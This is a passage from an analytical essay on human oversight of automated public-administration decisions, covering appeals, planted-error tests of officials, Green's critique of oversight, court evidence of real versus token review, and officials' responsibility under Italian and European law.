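Marchetti proposes an administrative appeal to a human decision-maker that is quick, informal and cheap. France's constitutional court allowed full automation only if the decision can be appealed, and the authority that hears the appeal must not rely on the algorithm alone.

A reviewer who decides afresh from the documents does not have to replicate the algorithm's process, so Marchetti's first worry about appeals does not apply. Marchetti's second worry is that a successful appeal against a faulty or biased system may undermine both the results for everyone and the speed that justified automation. Undermining the results would, however, help other people harmed by the same fault.

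Another reason appeals take little staff time is that few people use them. If one in ten of the 495 people with wrong flags appealed and all of them won, the reviews would take less than 40 hours at 45 minutes each, and about 445 people would still be without their benefit. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or the knowledge to appeal. The Defender of Rights receives few complaints about algorithms and suggests that this is because people see the outcome but not the process behind it. A refusal letter should therefore at least say that a system flagged the claim.

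### Testing officials with planted errors

The office can measure whether officials catch errors by taking files that investigators have already settled, attaching wrong outputs to some of them, and mixing all of these files with current work. Officials should know that such tests take place, but not which files are tests, and no real person's benefit should depend on a test file.

Suppose the office plants 50 wrong flags over several months and officials catch 20. The catch rate is 40%, but with so few trials luck could have moved the figure considerably. One standard method includes in the 95% interval every true catch rate *p* for which

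|0.40 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 50)

This gives a range of about 28% to 54%. If officials caught 80 of 200 planted errors, the rate would still be 40%, but the range would narrow to about 33% to 47%. The formula assumes that catches are independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if one diligent official made most of them.

If real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones, officials with a catch rate of 40% would clear 198 of the 495 wrong flags and miss 297. Across the interval for the catch rate, between about 230 and 360 people would wrongly lose their benefit.

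The test must also include correct flags, because an official who rejected every flag would catch all 50 errors. Suppose the office includes 50 correct flags and officials reject 10 of them. They then reject 40% of the wrong flags and 20% of the correct ones, so they can partly tell the two apart. If they rejected 20 of the correct flags, they would be doing no better than chance.

Comparing test results with everyday work can help locate the problem. With an override rate of 2%, officials correct at most 12 of 495 real errors, or about 2%. If the same officials catch 40% of planted errors, they may have the skill to find mistakes but not the time or confidence to act on them. The planted errors may also have been too easy to spot, so the office should check that before it blames working conditions.

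The office can compare measures in the same way. Suppose a second group records its own judgment before seeing the score and catches 30 of 50 planted errors, while the first group catches 20 of 50. If the measure made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 20. The result would therefore give some support for adopting the measure, but the office would have good reason to repeat the test.

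Planted errors may also keep people alert. Sterz and colleagues explain that when a system works well for a long time, it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere, and they can slip into "learned carelessness". An official who knows that some outputs will be wrong has more reason to keep checking.

The test takes a moderate amount of time. At 45 minutes each, 100 test files take 75 hours, plus the time to prepare them. But the method cannot reveal a bias that shows only across many files. Some staff may also see the test as a trap, especially if managers use the results to punish individuals.

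### The objection that oversight excuses bad systems

Green doubts that organising human checks better will make them work. The argument starts from a survey of 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green concludes from experiments like those described earlier that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect.

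Part of the difficulty is that governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green considers finding the mistakes harder than making the prediction.

The second claim is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the chief of police blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose the system bore more of the responsibility. Better oversight would not remove this objection, because some uses would be unjust even if the system made no errors. A convincing check would make those uses harder to oppose.

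Green would require a public body to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in an important decision before adopting it, but would not abolish human oversight. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, whether an algorithm is appropriate would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
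|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide | Only people decide |

Where the table lists "mainly or only people", the algorithm may contribute only if rigorous research shows that it helps. The body would also need evidence that people can oversee the system. Developers would first run quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, then experiments with the professionals who will use the system. Finally, the body would need a plan for monitoring the system in use.

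The public, or a body answerable to it, would then have to approve the report. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have needed the council's approval before using surveillance technology. The council receives a public report on the technology's uses and effects and discusses it at an open meeting.

Under this procedure, the benefits office might get approval to use its model to choose which files to open, since checking its flags uncovers irregular claims far faster than a random search. The office would struggle to justify using the same flags as recommendations to refuse claims.

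Sterz and colleagues accept that many experiments support Green's criticism, but they call the research mixed and point to cases in which human operators did find a system's errors. Green acknowledges one of these, the Allegheny study, and leaves open how far oversight can improve. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too general. An official with a payslip and 45 minutes is much better able to find an error than someone who has only a score and a short profile.

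Public approval has its own weaknesses. Under a similar American proposal, a public body would publish the algorithm and its data and invite comments. Marchetti doubts that outsiders could properly examine a complex system this way. Suppliers' intellectual property rights could also block publication. Green admits that getting the public to take part effectively remains difficult. A political body may also approve a harmful system because it is popular. The Dutch benefits service tightened its checks under political pressure to fight fraud, and an open vote in 2013 might well have endorsed its risk model.

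Green's view also conflicts with Article 14(2) of Law 132 over who should answer for mistakes. Green would hold frontline staff less accountable if their leaders adopted a flawed system without evidence that anyone could oversee it. Article 14(2) makes the person who makes the decision solely responsible for it, with no such exception.

An Italian public body could not replace the human check with prior approval, because the non-exclusivity principle requires a human contribution and Article 22 of the GDPR often does too. But it could add an approval stage, and planted-error tests would supply much of the evidence Green wants. With a catch rate of 40%, the city council would have to decide in public, before buying the model, whether it could accept that about 300 people would wrongly lose their benefit.

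## How courts and auditors tell a real check from a formal one

Suppose the city refuses a benefit claim that its model flagged. An official signed the refusal, but the claimant suspects that the official looked only at the flag. The claimant has never seen the official's screen and does not know how long the official spent on the file. If the claimant sues, the court will have to reconstruct the check from records that the city created and still holds.

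### What a challenger has to show

A challenger may first have to prove that the public body used a system at all. Training slides from ANCI Marche (2026), the association of municipalities in the Marche region, summarise judgment 758/2026 of the regional administrative court, in which a company contested its exclusion from a tender. The company argued that the report behind the exclusion was so illogical and generic that someone must have used undeclared AI without properly checking the text, which would breach the reserve of humanity. It lost, partly because it had not proved that anyone used AI.

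Outsiders can rarely prove from the text alone that someone used AI to write a report, since people also write illogical reports. Article 30(5) of the Public Contracts Code helps a little by requiring public bodies to publish a list of the technologies they use to automate procurement. But the list would not reveal that an employee had pasted a file into a chatbot, which may be what happened in a case like this one.

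French law makes it easier to prove whether a human check was real. Ferrari Zumbini explains in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, a comparison of several legal systems, that a French decision based on algorithmic processing is void unless it includes a notice of the processing. On request, the public body must also explain how far the processing contributed to the decision and which data and weightings were applied to the person.

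The claimant must then show that the human contribution was missing. The proof required depends on how one reads the Council of State's 2019 formula, which can mean that a person must act or only that a person must be able to act. In judgment 5117/2023, quoted by Benelli, the Council accepted an evaluation platform provided that it allowed people to revise the results. If being able to act is enough, the claimant would have to show that the official could not realistically have changed the outcome. If a person must act, the claimant need only show that nobody examined the case.

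The rules of evidence partly make up for the claimant's lack of information. Under Article 64 of Italy's code of procedure for the administrative courts, each side must supply the evidence available to it. The judge can order a public body to produce documents it holds, and can draw conclusions from how a party behaves during the case. The claimant can therefore start a case without the city's logs, but needs a specific reason for suspicion, such as a refusal letter that ignores the payslip the claimant sent.

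A natural person can also rely on the GDPR, which requires an organisation to be able to show that it complies. If the city says Article 22 does not apply because an official was involved, it should be able to show what the official did. A company cannot use this argument, so the company in the Marche case would have had to rely on Italian administrative law.

### What the public body must produce

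A public body cannot refuse to hand over records because a computer system makes them hard to retrieve. The Council of State decided this in judgment 4929/2025, which *I procedimenti algoritmici e il diritto di accesso agli atti* (Botti, 2026) describes. Several private parties wanted documents about regional agricultural subsidies from someone else's farm file to prepare a civil claim. The authority objected that fully automated algorithms assessed the subsidies centrally, and that it could extract the data only by commissioning the operator of the national agricultural information system.

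The judges rejected this defence. The authority was responsible for managing and paying the subsidies, so it could not use as an excuse that its own computer systems were unknowable. Botti adds that accepting the excuse could suggest that the authority had made its decision without full access to the facts behind it.

This gives a challenger a useful argument about the human check, although the case concerned only access to documents. If a body cannot retrieve the data behind a decision, its official probably could not have compared the output with those data before signing. The body can answer that the official saw the data at the time and the system later deleted them, but then it must explain why it kept no copy.

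The body must also give reasons that people can understand. In judgment 7003/2022, the Naples court extended procedural guarantees to support tools and held that a complex calculation strengthens the duty to give reasons, because the body must make its decision comprehensible as well as knowable. A city therefore cannot shorten its explanation just because an official made the final choice.

The Lazio regional court connected these duties in judgment 1895/2026. According to the extract in ANCI Marche, it based human control on the Constitution, the Digital Administration Code and Law 241 of 1990, which requires intelligible and verifiable reasons and protects participation and access to documents. Ragone reports that the judges also used the AI Act as a "parametro interpretativo evolutivo" (an evolving guide to interpretation) for Italian law. They did so although the Act's oversight duties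 did not yet apply. A claimant can therefore cite the Act to argue what an adequate check involves, but a court would find it harder to use it to enforce a specific duty that is not yet in force, such as keeping logs for six months.

A public body that documents its check can win in court. Botti quotes another Council of State ruling, where the judges found that the administration had correctly verified that an automated tool followed its criteria. They emphasised that the law, not the tool, set those criteria, and that the deciding official must check how the tool applied them. This standard suits a rule-based system but would be hard to apply to the city's fraud score, which does not come from criteria in the law.

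### Explanations and source code

In February 2025, the CJEU set out what an explanation of a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR must contain (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

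The judges suggested that a company could explain how much the result would have changed with different personal data. The benefits office might tell a claimant that the score would have been 0.41 instead of 0.83 if the income report had arrived on time. The claimant could then prove that it did. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law may not deny access in every case that involves a trade secret.

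The Spanish Supreme Court went further on source code in its judgment of 11 September 2025 on BOSCO, a program that determines whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Ferrari Zumbini notes that the court recognised the right of the non-profit Civio to see the code. Lower courts had accepted the government's objections based on intellectual property and security. Since BOSCO applies eligibility rules, outsiders who read the code can look for differences between the program and the law.

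To determine whether the human check was real, a court needs separate evidence of what the official did, because neither an explanation of the score nor the source code shows this. Even if a score of 0.83 can be explained perfectly, the official may have clicked "confirm" without opening the file. An official may also have carefully decided a claim from payslips when nobody can explain the score.

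### Evidence about the official

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case between Uber and drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that the decisions were not solely automated because staff in a specialised risk team had reviewed the cases. The lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that the reviewers had really influenced the result. It called the human intervention not much more than a purely symbolic act, and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the automated decisions.

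Both courts heard that people had been involved. The appeal court wanted more evidence than the existence of a review team, and a public body that relies on an official's signature should expect similar questions. The appeal court's judgment does not bind Italian administrative courts, but it interprets Article 22, which also applies to public bodies.

Different records answer different questions about the official's work, and each can mislead.

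| Evidence | Suggests a real check | Suggests token involvement | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access log | The official opened the payslips before deciding | The official opened only the score | The official may have used a paper file or telephoned the claimant |
| Time per file | There was enough time to read the documents | The official confirmed within seconds | A window can stay open while the official does something else |
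| Information on the screen | The official saw the evidence and the score's known error rate | The screen showed only a score and a "confirm" button | The official may not have read what was there |
| Authority to depart | Earlier overrides took effect | A manager had to approve each override and usually refused | An official can have full authority and never use it |
| Statement of reasons | It answers the claimant's particular points | The same paragraph appears in hundreds of decisions | Someone can write convincing reasons after the decision |

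Records are more reliable together than alone. If the log shows that the official opened the June payslip, and the written reasons correctly explain why June's income exceeded the limit, the city has good evidence of a check. If the reasons refer to a payslip that nobody opened, the text probably came from somewhere else.

A change to the system's input can also be evidence of a real check. ANCI Marche describes an experiment at the regional council of Calabria in which a chatbot helped the transparency official handle a disputed request for documents. A staff member added accounts that the council had already published so that the chatbot could refine its answer. If the council kept both versions, an outsider could see what the staff member contributed.

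A real check is harder to prove when the official agrees with the system than when they disagree. Ferrari Zumbini suggests that an official who departs from a score should explain why, whereas one who agrees can simply cite the algorithm's criteria. This saves time, but it makes careful agreement look the same as automatic agreement. A public body that requires officials to cite a fact from the file in both cases will find its confirmations easier to defend in court.

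How much checking a court can expect is also disputed. Botti wants officials to verify the system's proposal, change it completely if necessary, and explain this in the reasons for the decision. But Botti does not want them to repeat the whole investigation, because the technology would then slow the procedure down. An official can meet both demands when checking a rule-based system's proposal, but can test a fraud flag only by investigating the claim.

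### What an auditor can see

A court usually hears about one decision, while an auditor can compare hundreds. Suppose an auditor examines the access log for 120 refusals. In 84 of them, the official opened the claimant's documents and took five and a half minutes on average. In the other 36, the official opened only the score and took half a minute, so apparently nobody checked those refusals against the evidence. The average across all 120 is four minutes, which might look sufficient for simple claims, so an auditor who looked only at the average could miss the 36.

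The auditor should then ask whether the official consulted paper documents in those 36 cases. If not, the city ought to reopen all of them, including those whose claimants never complained. The auditor can also look for identical reasons across files, compare overrides by different officials, and plant errors to test whether officials notice them.

Public bodies do not always keep the necessary records. The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. In a survey reported by ANCI Marche, 45 Italian public bodies described 120 AI projects and classified 95% of them as not high-risk. This was their own classification, so the true share may be lower. For systems that are not high-risk, Law 132 requires public bodies to make their use of AI traceable. Ferrari Zumbini interprets this as a duty to document when and how a body used an algorithm, which data the algorithm processed and what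 intermediate results it produced.

Those records would still not show what the official did. The city would also need to log which documents the official opened, what the official decided before and after seeing the score, and who approved any override. Keeping such logs also means monitoring employees. Italian law requires employers, public ones included, to inform staff about fully automated monitoring systems used to assess their performance, and the 1970 Workers' Statute restricts remote surveillance at work. A public body could reduce the conflict by using the logs to investigate contested decisions and test the procedure, but not to rank staff by speed.

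### Whether courts annul decisions for an empty check

None of the Italian rulings usually cited on human control is a clear example of a court annulling a public decision because the official's check was only formal. The 2019 judgments were decided on grounds of opacity, judgment 4929/2025 concerned access to documents, and the company in the Marche case failed to prove that anyone had used AI. Ragone and ANCI Marche cite judgment 1895/2026 for its general principle. The Uber judgment is the closest precedent, but it concerned a private company.

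ANCI Marche states that a decision taken without respecting the reserve of humanity can be annulled. In practice, a challenger has less reason to prove that the human check was only formal if the decision has a more visible defect. A failure to give reasons, for example, is often easier to prove because the judge can see it in the decision itself.

Ferrari Zumbini and colleagues in other countries examined how different legal systems would treat hypothetical cases. In one, an online platform tells an applicant "You are not entitled to the bonus" without explanation. In another, a city refuses a business licence by citing an AI program's negative opinion and a vague public interest. Such decisions would be unlawful in nearly all the legal systems they studied. A judge could annul either refusal without finding out whether an official had examined the application.

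A public body might try to repair the defect by giving proper reasons once the case reaches court, as English law sometimes allows. Italian courts are more reluctant to accept this. Ferrari Zumbini explains that late reasons would generally not save a decision that originally referred only to the algorithm. This matters for human checks because an official who first examines the file after the claimant sues has not checked the original decision.

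A different rule may keep some decisions valid even when the official's check was only formal. Under Article 21-octies of Law 241, a court does not annul a decision for a breach of procedure or form if the law left the public body no choice and the result plainly could not have been different. Suppose the income limit is €1,500, the claimant earned €1,600, and the official refused the claim without opening the file. The city could argue that a careful official would have had to refuse it too.

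The claimant could reply that human control is more than a procedural formality, and cite the constitutional basis the Lazio court gave it in 2026. Higher courts would have to settle that dispute. The city's argument is much weaker where officials have discretion, because nobody can show that a person who actually weighed the interests would have reached the same result.

English courts have another way to deal with officials who always follow a system. If a statute requires an authority to consider individual cases, the authority may not "fetter its discretion" by applying a rigid policy instead. Ferrari Zumbini thinks courts could apply this rule to algorithms. A claimant would need to show, for example, that the office refused every case that scored above 80. That may be easier to prove than what one official thought about one file.

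Courts can order remedies other than annulment. In February 2023 the labour court in Rome found that a teacher had missed a substitute post because of a gross error by the algorithm. According to the research foundation Astrid (2023), the court recognised her right to the post and ordered the ministry to pay damages, but did not clarify the legal nature of the ministry's liability. Other courts have disagreed about whether the program's method for assigning substitutes was lawful, so this ruling does not establish that every teacher the program passed over can claim damages.

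### Responsibility without control

The Rome court ordered the ministry to pay, but under Law 132 the person who uses AI is solely responsible for the decision. Such arrangements risk creating what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the technological system. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447.

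The benefits official could easily end up in that position. Other people bought the model, set the threshold and allowed five minutes per file, but the official's signature will be on each wrong refusal that investigators find.

A defender of Law 132 can reply that sole responsibility gives the official a reason not to sign without checking. An official who must answer for a refusal can insist on seeing the payslip, learning the model's error rate and having enough time before signing. Ferrari Zumbini infers from the law's wording that officials must be free to override the output and have a duty not to accept it passively.

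The reply is persuasive only if the official can refuse safely. If a manager then gives the file to a colleague who signs faster, the official avoids blame but the claimant gains nothing. A written refusal would be more useful if the public body had to keep it. If an official recorded that five minutes were not enough to obtain the claimant's documents, the note would show in a later case that the managers knew about the problem, which would make it harder to blame only the person who signed.

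Italian law also limits officials' financial risk. Article 28 of the Constitution makes officials directly responsible for acts that violate people's rights, but extends civil liability to the state and other public bodies. The state can generally recover its financial losses from an official only if the official acted with intent or gross negligence. Officials can still face disciplinary proceedings or public blame.

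Ferrari Zumbini argues that automation extends the public body's own responsibility to the choice, design and monitoring of the system, much as a manufacturer is responsible for a product. In Estonia, choosing an algorithm that is too opaque or unreliable can breach official duties. This places responsibility on the people who had the most control. It is compatible with Law 132 if "solely responsible" means that nobody may attribute the decision to the machine, but not if it means that the official's responsibility releases everyone else in the organisation.

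A signature helps establish who must answer for a decision. In Austria, an authorised person must approve written administrative decisions, and Ferrari Zumbini observes that even a merely formal signature shows that a responsible person exists. But Ragone insists that it does not show that this person made the decision. If a court treated the signature as proof of both, public bodies could satisfy the non-exclusivity principle with a signature alone and leave the official with the blame.

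### The ability to contest

Some of these difficulties would matter less if the affected person could easily contest the result. A claimant who knows that income caused the refusal can show a payslip to someone with the power to correct it, without having to prove what the official was thinking. On this view, the law should put less weight on the official's signature and more on usable explanations and quick remedies.

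In 2022, local authorities in the Chinese province of Henan manipulated a COVID-19 tracking system to give red health codes to hundreds of people who planned to protest about a financial scandal, which stopped them from travelling. Officials had real control over the system and abused it. According to Ferrari Zumbini, no court annulled the restrictions. Human involvement did not protect the people affected because they had no effective way to challenge the officials.

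Ferrari Zumbini identifies conditions for an effective challenge to an automated decision. People must know that an algorithm affected the decision about them and be able to get the information they need. Judges need technical knowledge or expert help, and procedural rules that can handle technical evidence and trade secrets. The court must also be able to provide a suitable remedy. These conditions depend on one another, since a right to the source code is of little use to a claimant who cannot afford an expert to read it.

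A successful challenge can come too late to help. In Austria, the affected person must be able to interrupt an automated procedure and ask for a human assessment before the authority decides. A claimant could then correct a wrong income figure without first losing the benefit. In France, by contrast, universities could keep their selection criteria confidential during admissions. Botti reports that the Constitutional Council upheld this in 2020, in a case brought by a students' union, but required access to the criteria, including any use of algorithms, once the procedure had ended. An applicant might therefore learn of an error only after the places had been filled.

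The ability to contest a decision cannot replace the official's check, since few people appeal and a successful appeal may correct only one refusal. Ferrari Zumbini favours letting people challenge the algorithm together with the individual decision, much as they can already challenge a general administrative rule together with a measure that applies it to them. If the court found the algorithm unlawful, the public body would have a reason to review every decision based on it.

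Organisations such as Civio and the teachers' union Gilda may be better placed than individuals to bring such challenges, because they can compare many people's experiences and pay for technical help. A person who has lost a benefit usually has only one refusal letter to work from and a limited time to appeal.
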